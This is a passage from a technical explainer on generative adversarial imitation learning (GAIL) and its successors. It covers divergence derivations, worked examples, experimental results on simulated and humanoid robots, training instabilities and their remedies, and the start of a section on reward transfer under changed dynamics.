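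This is the objective of a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Searching for the least favourable cost function therefore amounts to training a discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network.

### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D(s,a) = \rho_\pi(s,a) / (\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a))$. Substituting it back shows what GAIL minimises. The standard way to compare two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

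$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

If we rescale both occupancy measures to sum to 1, the best discriminator's score is $-\log 4 + 2 D_{\text{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E)$, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ ranges from 0, when the two measures are equal, to $\log 2$, when they have no state-action pair in common. (Ho and Ermon omit the factors of 1/2 from their definition, so their divergence is twice as large.) GAIL therefore minimises the divergence from the expert minus $\lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy term. At $\lambda = 0$, the only solution is the expert's policy.

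Other measures of distance lead to other algorithms. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice of $\psi^*$ as central to imitation and treats GAIL as the standard example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also covers alternatives such as optimal-transport distances, which measure how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

### The algorithm

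GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator. Both start with random weights, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that $D$ rises on the learner's state-action pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost and improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning.

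The third step scores each action by adding up the discounted costs, $\log D$, from that action to the end of the trajectory, and makes actions with low totals more likely. If the robot has drifted away from the demonstrated path, an action that brings it back gets a lower total because expert-like states follow it. Behavioural cloning has no comparable signal, since it only compares single actions in recorded states.

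In image generation, the generator can use the discriminator's gradient directly, which shows how each pixel should change. But a robot's actions affect later states through dynamics that the learner does not know, so GAIL has to use trial and error to find which actions lower the cost. Zheng and colleagues describe a later variant, MGAIL, that learns a model of the environment so that it can use the exact gradient.

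For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the estimated gradient is noisy. TRPO measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states in the sampled trajectories.

GAIL has the same alternating structure as guided cost learning but is derived quite differently. Neither method queries the expert for more data during training.

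### Which way round the discriminator points

In the 2016 GAIL paper, $D$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. In the image method of Goodfellow and colleagues, $D$ is the probability that an image is real, and many later imitation papers follow that convention. For example, in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues define $D$ as the probability that a pair came from the expert, and note that GAIL does the opposite.

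The learner's reward is $-\log D$ in the 2016 convention and $-\log(1 - D)$ in the reversed one. Combining the reward formula from one convention with a discriminator from the other will train the policy to avoid the demonstrated behaviour.

### An example with one state

Suppose there is only one state, where the expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. The learner starts by choosing each direction half the time. The best discriminator, in the 2016 convention, gives

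$$D(\text{left}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.8} = 0.385, \qquad D(\text{right}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} = 0.714.$$

The costs are $\log 0.385 = -0.96$ for left and $\log 0.714 = -0.34$ for right. Left has the lower cost, so the policy step makes it more likely. The table shows further values for the learner, with a freshly trained discriminator each time.

| Learner goes left | D for left | D for right | Cost of left | Cost of right |
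|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.385 | 0.714 | −0.96 | −0.34 |
| 60% | 0.429 | 0.667 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.529 | 0.333 | −0.64 | −1.10 |

The gap between the costs of going left and right shrinks as the learner approaches going left 80% of the time, and changes sign if it goes past that. Small policy updates are therefore important. A learner that fully optimised its policy against the first discriminator would always go left, because left has the lower cost. The next discriminator would then give right a much lower cost than left, and the learner would swing back. Training can be unstable even with small updates.

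Once the learner matches the expert, both actions receive the same reward, so the training signal vanishes. For the same expert, maximum-entropy IRL would assign left a reward $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than right, because that difference makes left four times as likely. A new learner could train on that reward from scratch.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* explains why GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. Matching occupancy measures constrains which states the policy visits, but it does not force any set of values to satisfy the equation that links a state's value to its reward and the next state's value. A later method, AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator to recover a reusable reward.

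### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one of these, Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the other five, a body has to move forward. The hardest was Humanoid, where 376 numbers describe the state and 17 describe each action.

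The experts were policies that the researchers had trained with TRPO on each task's true cost. Orsini and colleagues later found that such demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. Each demonstrated trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The researchers did not use the true cost to train the imitators, only to score them.

The experiments compared GAIL with three other methods. The first was behavioural cloning, which trained on 70% of the state-action pairs and stopped when its error on the other 30% stopped falling. The other two, feature matching and the game-theoretic version, were based on linear cost classes and used exactly as much interaction with the environment as GAIL. All four methods trained policies of the same size, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

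The next table shows the published MuJoCo scores, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100. It covers the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations for each task and leaves out the game-theoretic method.

| Task | Demonstrated trajectories | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | not reported | −61 |
| | 18 | 98 | not reported | 89 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 21 | 101 |
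| | 25 | 84 | 17 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| | 25 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 54 | 73 |
| | 25 | 24 | 65 | 102 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | −46 | 76 |
| | 25 | 77 | −118 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 53 | 107 |
| | 240 | 59 | 54 | 108 |

GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance in every setting except Reacher with four trajectories. On Humanoid, it matched or slightly exceeded the expert with every set of demonstrations, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 trajectories. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper but worse than a random policy on Ant, which fits the argument that a linear cost function works only if its features suit the task. On the three classic problems, all the methods that trained in the environment came close to the expert in most settings, and feature matching sometimes scored slightly higher than GAIL.

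Reacher was the only task where behavioral cloning beat GAIL. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy. Adding a small entropy term ($\lambda = 0.001$) raised its score from −61 to 28, still far below cloning's 82. With 11 trajectories, the two methods were about equal. Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on any other task, so the part of the theory that rewards randomness had almost no effect on the results.

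Some individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern. On Walker, cloning scored 89 with 11 trajectories but only 19 with 18 trajectories and 24 with 25 trajectories, and it is hard to see why more data would have hurt. The researchers averaged over seven policies trained from different random starting weights for the classic tasks and Reacher, but not for the five locomotion tasks, which include Walker, so a single unlucky training run may explain the drop.

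### How much practice GAIL needs

GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but it needs a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, the smallest set of demonstrations contained only about 4,000 state-action pairs, while training took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 pairs each, or 75 million in total. The other four locomotion tasks took 25 million pairs each. According to Ho and Ermon, this was comparable to the amount TRPO needed to train the experts on the true cost function. By avoiding the inner loop, GAIL thus needed about as much interaction as one ordinary run of reinforcement learning. That is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot taking 50 actions a second would need more than 17 days of continuous movement to collect 75 million pairs.

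Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training significantly, since cloning needs no interaction with the environment. Orsini and colleagues tested this in a study that trained more than 500,000 agents and found very little overall gain in most environments. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, because the other networks, including the discriminator, still had random weights and gave it meaningless feedback.

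### Was cloning really so weak?

The 2016 results gave cloning a reputation for failing when demonstrations are scarce. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that much of cloning's disadvantage came from how researchers had prepared the data. Ho and Ermon gave the learners 50 state-action pairs spread along a much longer trajectory instead of 50 consecutive steps, and later studies copied the practice. Orsini and colleagues, for example, kept every 20th pair to make the tasks harder.

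Li and colleagues trained cloning on one complete trajectory, instead of keeping only one of every 20 steps, and added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights that reduces overfitting. Cloning then nearly matched the expert on MuJoCo locomotion tasks. These simulations are almost deterministic and always start from similar positions, so a policy that copies the expert accurately keeps reaching states from the recording. Dropping 19 of every 20 steps removes most of those states from the training data.

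Thinning the demonstrations affects adversarial methods much less, because the learner fills the gaps through practice. For example, *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a method that compares pairs of successive states. It reports an average score on four locomotion tasks of 99.1 with complete demonstrations and 96.3 with only one in ten of the expert's state pairs.

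So the 2016 experiments show that GAIL works better with incomplete recordings, but not that cloning needs many demonstrations on these tasks. Li and colleagues also studied distribution matching without practice. They proved that cloning is the unique best solution in a simple version of this problem, with finitely many states and one demonstrated trajectory. Without practice, the learner has no information about states outside the recording, so matching occupancy measures has no advantage over cloning.

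### Imitation from states alone

GAIL requires a record of the demonstrator's actions, but a video of someone walking shows only the body's movement, not the forces the muscles apply. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) adapts the method to such recordings. Its algorithm, GAIfO, gives the discriminator a state and the next state, $D(s,s')$, instead of a state and an action, and keeps the rest of the training loop the same.

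Torabi and colleagues adapt the theory by defining an occupancy measure for transitions, which records how often a policy moves from one state to another. They prove that their version of IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose measure matches the expert's. But several policies can now share the same measure. If two motor commands have the same effect, it is impossible to tell from the recording which one the demonstrator used. They accept this because the goal is to have the same effect on the environment as the expert.

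A discriminator that receives only one state at a time cannot always tell the learner from the expert. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert who moves clockwise around a circle. A learner that moves anticlockwise visits the same places equally often, but the discriminator can detect the difference in direction from pairs of successive states.

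Torabi and colleagues compared GAIfO with GAIL, which had access to the demonstrator's actions, and with two methods that did not. The first, behavioural cloning from observation, learns by exploration which action leads from one state to another, then uses this to infer the demonstrator's missing actions and imitate them. The second rewards the learner for being in the same situation as the demonstrator at the same moment.

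On tasks such as balancing a double pendulum, hopping and walking, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL and in most cases far better than cloning with inferred actions or using a time-matched reward. Cloning did well on the double pendulum but poorly at hopping and walking, probably because small errors built up. The time-matched reward failed on the pendulum, where the learner only has to keep the pole upright and doesn't need to match the expert's timing.

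The researchers also trained GAIfO on images. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the policy received the last four frames and the discriminator received three consecutive frames. GAIfO did worse than the expert, which had learned from exact positions and speeds, but it did as well as a policy that learned from the same kind of images with the true reward. This suggests that learning from images limited its performance more than the lack of actions in the demonstrations did.

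The larger study by Orsini and colleagues also found that adversarial imitation works almost as well without actions. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the learner did better when the discriminator ignored the actions in the human demonstrations. According to Burnwal and colleagues, the gap between the objectives with and without actions depends on how differently the learner and the expert choose among actions that produce the same transition. There is no gap if only one action can produce each transition.

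Learning without actions made it possible to train simulated characters and robots on recordings of human motion. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, uses a discriminator on state transitions to make animated characters move in the style of motion clips. Even if a character can't physically reproduce a human actor's movements exactly, the discriminator still guides it towards similar ones.

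Researchers were still using this technique on humanoid robots in October 2026. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains a robot to dodge fast-moving objects, using 90 clips of people dodging that the researchers first adapted to the robot's body. It uses four discriminators, one each for dodging left, right, forwards and backwards, and the desired escape direction determines which one scores the movement. *DAMP* (2026) trains humanoid walking with a reward that combines the discriminator's output, which encourages natural movement, with a separate task reward, which specifies what the robot should achieve.

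## Why is adversarial imitation hard to train, and what has helped?

The humanoid robots of 2026 still learn from discriminators, but their training differs from the 2016 algorithm in many details. Researchers made most of the changes because adversarial imitation kept failing in the same few ways. The reward can favour long or short episodes regardless of what the learner does in them. The discriminator can separate learner from expert so easily that its output is useless as a reward, or it can rely on a difference that has nothing to do with the task. Results can also depend on settings that papers barely mention.

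### Rewards with a fixed sign

From here on, $D$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, so GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive. An alternative, $\log D$, is always negative. The sign matters in tasks that can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over, because the learner then in effect gets zero reward at every later step. That is worse than continuing under GAIL's reward but better than continuing under $\log D$.

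If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every input, each step earns a reward of 0.69 under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. Without discounting, a robot that stays upright for 100 steps earns a total of 69 or −69, while one that falls after 10 steps earns 7 or −7. The robot therefore learns to stay up under the first formula and to fall at once under the second, in both cases without learning anything from the expert.

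In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the positive formula and a discriminator fixed at 0.5, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score. Although it used no demonstrations, it scored higher than behavioural cloning.

A positive reward does harm in tasks that the learner should finish quickly, because the learner can earn more by taking longer. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. The learner takes four, because it goes back from the halfway point to the start once before finishing. The step from start to halfway makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator gives it 0.5 and its reward is 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps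 but only a quarter of the learner's, so it gets 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back never appears in the demonstrations and earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 in total and the detour earns 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) removes this bias by treating the end of an episode as a state, called an absorbing state, in which the learner stays forever. An extra input to the discriminator marks whether a state is absorbing. Both the demonstrations and the learner's trajectories include the absorbing state, so the discriminator assigns it a reward like any other state instead of leaving it at zero. Every episode now has the same discounted length, $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps in the example, so adding a constant to the reward changes every return by the same amount and no longer favours long or short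 episodes. If we redo the example with the absorbing state and weight each visit by its discount, the direct route earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. People supplied 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely, but DAC quickly learned the task.

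Orsini and colleagues later found the same bias in a larger study. In tasks where episodes vary in length, GAIL's reward formula did much better than the others when absorbing states were left out, but the advantage disappeared once they were added. This casts some doubt on GAIL's 2016 results, because episodes in Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid all end when the body falls. But GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, so the survival bonus cannot be the whole explanation.

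DAC also needed, on average, about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL. GAIL collects fresh experience for each update and then discards it, while DAC stores all past experience and uses it repeatedly to train both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies, not just the current one. The correction for this is hard to estimate, but DAC worked well without it. Within a million steps, it was ahead of GAIL on every task tested. At 50 actions a second, a million steps take a robot about five and a half hours.

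### Saturation

In GAIL, a more accurate discriminator can provide a less useful reward. Suppose the discriminator is saturated, meaning it is so accurate that it gives the learner's behaviour only a 0.001 probability of coming from the expert. If the learner improves enough to raise this to 0.01, its reward rises from 0.001 to 0.010, a difference that the noise in reinforcement learning easily hides. An improvement from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the reward from 0.11 to 0.69.

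Image generators avoid this by maximising $\log D$, which rises from −6.9 at $D = 0.001$ to −4.6 at $D = 0.01$, but as a reward it is again always negative. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar flat region, because it stays at its maximum until the learner and the expert share some state-action pair. Some methods therefore use an optimal-transport distance, which keeps shrinking as the learner approaches the expert.

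The most common remedy is a gradient penalty. It adds a term to the discriminator's loss that discourages its output from changing sharply when the input changes slightly. In one version, with $z(x)$ as the discriminator's output before conversion to a probability, the term is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x z(x)\|^2\big].$$

The discriminator's output then changes gradually between the learner's states and the expert's, so a small improvement still earns a slightly higher reward. DAC uses a related penalty because a discriminator trained repeatedly on stored data overfits easily.

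Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways of restraining the discriminator. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify its input, did best overall. Gradient penalties did almost as well, as did dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that adversarial imitation papers had rarely used. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, the learner did very well without any restraint on the discriminator. The differences between methods appeared on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand. A very low learning rate for the discriminator, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, also seemed to act as a restraint.

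### Shortcuts

A discriminator can also tell the learner from the expert by a difference that is irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this problem gets worse as the learner improves. Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block. At first, the block is in the air in the expert's images and on the table in the learner's, so the discriminator can use its position to tell them apart. As the learner improves, that difference disappears, and the best remaining clue may be the brightness of the image or the position of some other object. If the discriminator relies on brightness, which the learner cannot change, the reward stops depending on how well the learner lifts the block, and performance declines.

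Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL could learn to lift a block but failed when two extra blocks lay on the table. A gradient penalty or weight decay does not reliably prevent this failure, because the demonstrations and the agent's attempts really do differ in ways irrelevant to the task, and the discriminator may learn those differences more easily than the relevant ones. When it does, stronger regularization can make the problem worse.

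TRAIL uses expert and learner images that can differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The first frames of each episode are suitable because neither the expert nor the learner has done anything yet. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, so that it unlearns whatever clue it was using. TRAIL also restarts an episode soon after the learner seems to be succeeding. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can still treat success as a sign of the expert.

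TRAIL reached expert performance on all four main tasks, including stacking objects and inserting a block. Restarting episodes early without the other change always did worse and failed completely at insertion. Reinforcement learning on the true reward, with the same demonstrations in its stored experience, solved only the lifting task. The true reward was zero until the robot succeeded, while the discriminator gave some guidance at every step.

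TRAIL also kept working when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. But someone has to know which part of the data can contain only irrelevant differences. The first frames of an episode work for lifting a block, but they would not help with an irrelevant difference that appears only later.

### Motion priors for legged robots

AMP, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses imitation for only part of the reward. The older method DeepMimic rewards a character for matching a recording frame by frame. If a push delays the character by half a second, it loses reward even if it recovers well. AMP's discriminator receives only short transitions, with no information about when in the recording they should occur. Its output becomes a style reward, which is added to a reward for the task:

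$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}}.$$

The task reward might be for walking at one metre per second. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMP moved from animation to robots. Escontrela and colleagues used AMP in place of a complicated hand-written reward for a four-legged robot, which then walked naturally and used little energy. Another group computed the reference motions with a simplified physical model instead of recording animals, and trained a four-legged robot to move quickly over varied ground.

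Lee and colleagues changed the discriminator's input. AMP's discriminator compares joint positions and velocities, which describe how a movement looks but not how a body keeps its balance. Theirs compares the motion of the centre of mass, angular momentum and the forces on the feet. In simulation, a humanoid could take pushes 16.7% stronger than with AMP and still recover 80% of the time, and its average recovery time fell by 47.9%.

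The style reward comes from a least-squares discriminator, whose output $D$ is a score instead of a probability. Training moves the score towards +1 for reference motions and −1 for the robot's. The reward is $\max[0,\, 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2]$, which is 1 at a score of +1, 0.75 at 0 and 0 at −1. If the discriminator scores all the robot's motions at −1 or below, the reward is always 0 and still gives no guidance.

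Human recordings make such rejection likely. Before training, researchers have to map the movements onto the robot's body, a step called retargeting. Afterward, the feet may slide or sink into the floor, or the movements may be ones that the robot's motors cannot produce. The robot cannot reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can use them to identify the recordings.

*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the recordings with the behaviour of a second policy. This tracking policy learns to follow the retargeted motion frame by frame in a physics simulator, so everything it does is physically possible. A separate task policy learns at the same time, and the discriminator compares the two policies' behaviour. After training, only the task policy runs on the robot.

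The researchers compared PDM with AMP on 12 motion clips and three simulated bodies. PDM's discriminator was the least able to tell its two sources apart on all 12 clips, but PDM followed the motion more accurately than AMP on only 7. The gains were largest on cartwheels and kicks, where the most accurate method was a simpler variant that first trained a tracking policy and then used a fixed recording of it. On running and walking, retargeting had left few errors to remove, and the new data helped little.

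Another experiment suggests that physical errors are only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied the random noise in a trained tracking policy's actions. With no noise, the discriminator soon separated the tracking policy from the task policy almost as it does in AMP, even though every movement was physically possible. Noise spread the tracking policy's states more widely, so they overlapped more with the task policy's. The task policy imitated most accurately with a moderate amount of noise. Too much noise made the tracking policy fail, and the task policy became less accurate too.

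PDM's task policies also worked on a real 42-kilogram humanoid. One policy, trained on a recording of someone climbing a 40-centimetre box, also climbed a 56-centimetre box without any sensor for the height. AMP failed to learn the climbing task in simulation from the same recording and sparse task reward. In simulated walking, where both methods had more detailed rewards, PDM needed about half as much mechanical work per metre as AMP at 0.5 metres per second, but only about 10% less at 1.5 metres per second.

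### Stable training with poor results

When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, and its average loss per sample is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A discriminator that has learned too little also produces this loss, so the value alone doesn't show that the learner has succeeded.

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, November 2026) reports such a case. Klask is a table-top game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. When the researchers trained GAIL in a simulation of the game, the discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, but the learner mostly stayed passively near the centre. In self-play, it scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for behavioural cloning, and it steered its own peg into a goal more often.

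To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball. The score always fell as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball. But the score only moved between 0.50 and 0.52 over the whole range of distances, and the learner didn't use such a small difference.

The cause is uncertain. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but the learner could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may have recognised the expert by the size of its actions, and Sohm and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. The discriminator's low accuracy doesn't fit this explanation well, because action size alone should identify nearly every step. However, the researchers froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%, which may have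 kept it from fully using this difference. Repeating the experiment with equal speed limits would help settle the question.

In one PDM test, Zhang and colleagues gradually replaced the tracking policy's reward for following the recording with a reward for resembling the task policy. The discriminator-based reward stayed near 0.69 throughout, but once the tracking reward was gone entirely, both policies failed, matching each other but not the recording.

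### Sensitivity to design choices

Orsini and colleagues' study of more than 50 design choices shows how hard it is to tell which part of a method is responsible for its results. Rescaling the observations to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it helped in some environments and hurt in others. Choices also interacted: a discriminator without regularization performed much worse at a normal learning rate than at a very low one, so an experiment that varied only the regularization could rank the options wrongly.

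Most such experiments use demonstrations from a trained policy. Orsini and colleagues also tested their conclusions on human demonstrations of two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. Restraining the discriminator still helped, and mattered more than it had with synthetic demonstrations. Hiding the actions from the discriminator helped with human demonstrations, although it generally hurt with synthetic ones. The best reward formula also changed, from AIRL's $\log D - \log(1-D)$ with synthetic demonstrations to GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ with human ones.

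The researchers suggest that this is because a learner often cannot match a person exactly. People pause to think, and in these recordings they stopped when they considered the task finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. AIRL's formula minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in principle imposes an infinite penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL has an upper limit, which limits the penalty for an unavoidable mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations had low scores and were probably failures.

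*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the study's finding that starting from a cloned policy brings almost no benefit. It proves a bound on the learner's shortfall in return that contains one term for the initial policy and another for the initial reward, and cloning reduces only the first.

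Their remedy gets the initial reward from the same cloned policy. For a maximum-entropy expert, the logarithm of the policy is

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are the values of the action and the state. This equals the true reward plus the expected change in $V$ from one state to the next. The changes cancel out along a trajectory except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The log-probability therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A single round of cloning can thus provide a starting point for both networks. Xu and colleagues proved that this improves the bound under mild assumptions, and their method outperformed existing ones in experiments.

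### A reward formula found by search

Since the reward formula matters so much, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for a better one. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of existing formulas with their results and wrote new ones that combined them. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured how closely it matched the expert. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

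$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell) + 1\big), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi} = \log D - \log(1-D).$$

Here $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, and $\ell$ measures how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the learner does. At $\ell = -2$, the learner visits the pair about seven times as often as the expert. The table compares the method, called DAIL, with formulas designed by people.

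| Method | Reward formula | At ℓ = −2 | At ℓ = 0 | At ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL | $\frac{1}{2}\sigma(\ell)(\tanh(\ell)+1)$ | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

FAIRL minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from AIRL. Its rewards can take extreme values, which probably explains why it did badly in both this study and Orsini and colleagues'. DAIL's reward stays between 0 and 1. A nearly random policy gets almost no reward under DAIL but still gets some under GAIL. DAIL's reward rises most usefully when its input is between −1 and 0, where most of the learner's behaviour fell during training.

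On Space Invaders, DAIL scored 12.5% higher than GAIL. It also did better than all the older formulas on two other simple games that were not used in the search. On locomotion tasks, its mean score was the highest, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. But when Chirra and colleagues repeated the games with five settings for restraining the discriminator, DAIL beat GAIL in three and lost in two, one of which had no restraint.

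DAIL's formula does not correspond to any standard divergence, so there is no proof that training brings the learner closer to the expert. Because its values are never negative, it also rewards survival when there is no absorbing state, just as GAIL's formula does. This is an advantage in games where surviving longer means a higher score.

### Doing without the adversarial game

Other researchers tried to remove the contest between policy and discriminator. ValueDICE (2020) rewrote the matching objective so that a learner could train on stored data. IQ-Learn (2021) learns only one function, $Q(s,a)$. The policy follows from it as in maximum causal entropy IRL, and rearranging the other equation of that method gives the reward:

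$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

The policy and the reward are always consistent with each other because both are derived from the same function, $Q$. But $Q$ also depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that this can make the reward inaccurate when the dynamics change.

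Both methods looked like possible successors to GAIL, but later results have been mixed. According to Chirra and colleagues, adversarial methods often match or outperform them and adapt more easily to demonstrations without actions.

More recent methods keep an explicit reward and limit how much it can change at each step, much as TRPO limits changes to the policy. Chen and colleagues proved that such updates make the expert's demonstrations more probable at every step, provided the learner can compute the best policy for each reward exactly. Their practical algorithm only approximates that policy, but it trained more stably than earlier methods on simulated robots.

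*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the computationally demanding part of that condition. Adversarial methods avoid the inner loop of classical IRL but lose its steady improvement. The paper's method, TRIRL, makes a small policy update and then corrects the reward to fit the resulting policy. It can therefore improve both steadily without solving the full reinforcement learning problem each time. On several difficult tasks, its combined score was 2.4 times that of the best existing imitation methods.

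### How much data theory requires

Researchers have long used penalties on the reward and the policy because they work in practice. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved that they can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Their algorithm penalises large rewards, averaged over the behaviour of both expert and learner, and penalises policies that move far from a reference policy. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ episodes of practice, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

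$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Earlier guarantees of similar generality had square roots in the denominators, so reducing the error bound by a factor of 10 took about 100 times as much data of each kind. Under the new bound, it takes only about 10 times as much.

However, the older results bound the difference in return between expert and learner, while the new one bounds an objective that includes the two penalties. The new bound holds for penalties of fixed strength, so it does not guarantee that the difference in return shrinks as fast. It also does not show that practice is necessary. When the expert always takes the same action in the same state, behavioural cloning achieves an error proportional to $1/N$ without practice.

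## Does a reward learned from demonstrations still work when the environment changes?

Zhou and colleagues' bounds assume that the learner faces the same environment after training as during it. That assumption fails under dynamics shift, for example when a robot loses a motor or finds a corridor blocked. A copied policy contains only the demonstrator's responses to the old environment, but a robot with a learned reward can practise again in the new one. This works only if the reward describes the goal. A reward can fit the demonstrations without doing so, by favouring the route that led to the goal before the change.

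### Why GAIL's discriminator cannot be reused

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 everywhere once training has succeeded.

Stopping training earlier doesn't help. The discriminator compares the expert with the learner's current behaviour, so its output depends on the learner's latest mistakes. In the earlier example, where the expert goes left 80% of the time, a learner that has overshot to 90% gets a reward of 0.64 for left and 1.10 for right. These rewards correct this learner by making it go right more often, but a new learner trained from scratch on the frozen rewards would go right every time.

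### Reward shaping

IRL does produce a reward that ranks actions, but several rewards can rank them identically in one environment and differently in another. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the most important case. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and define a new reward

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

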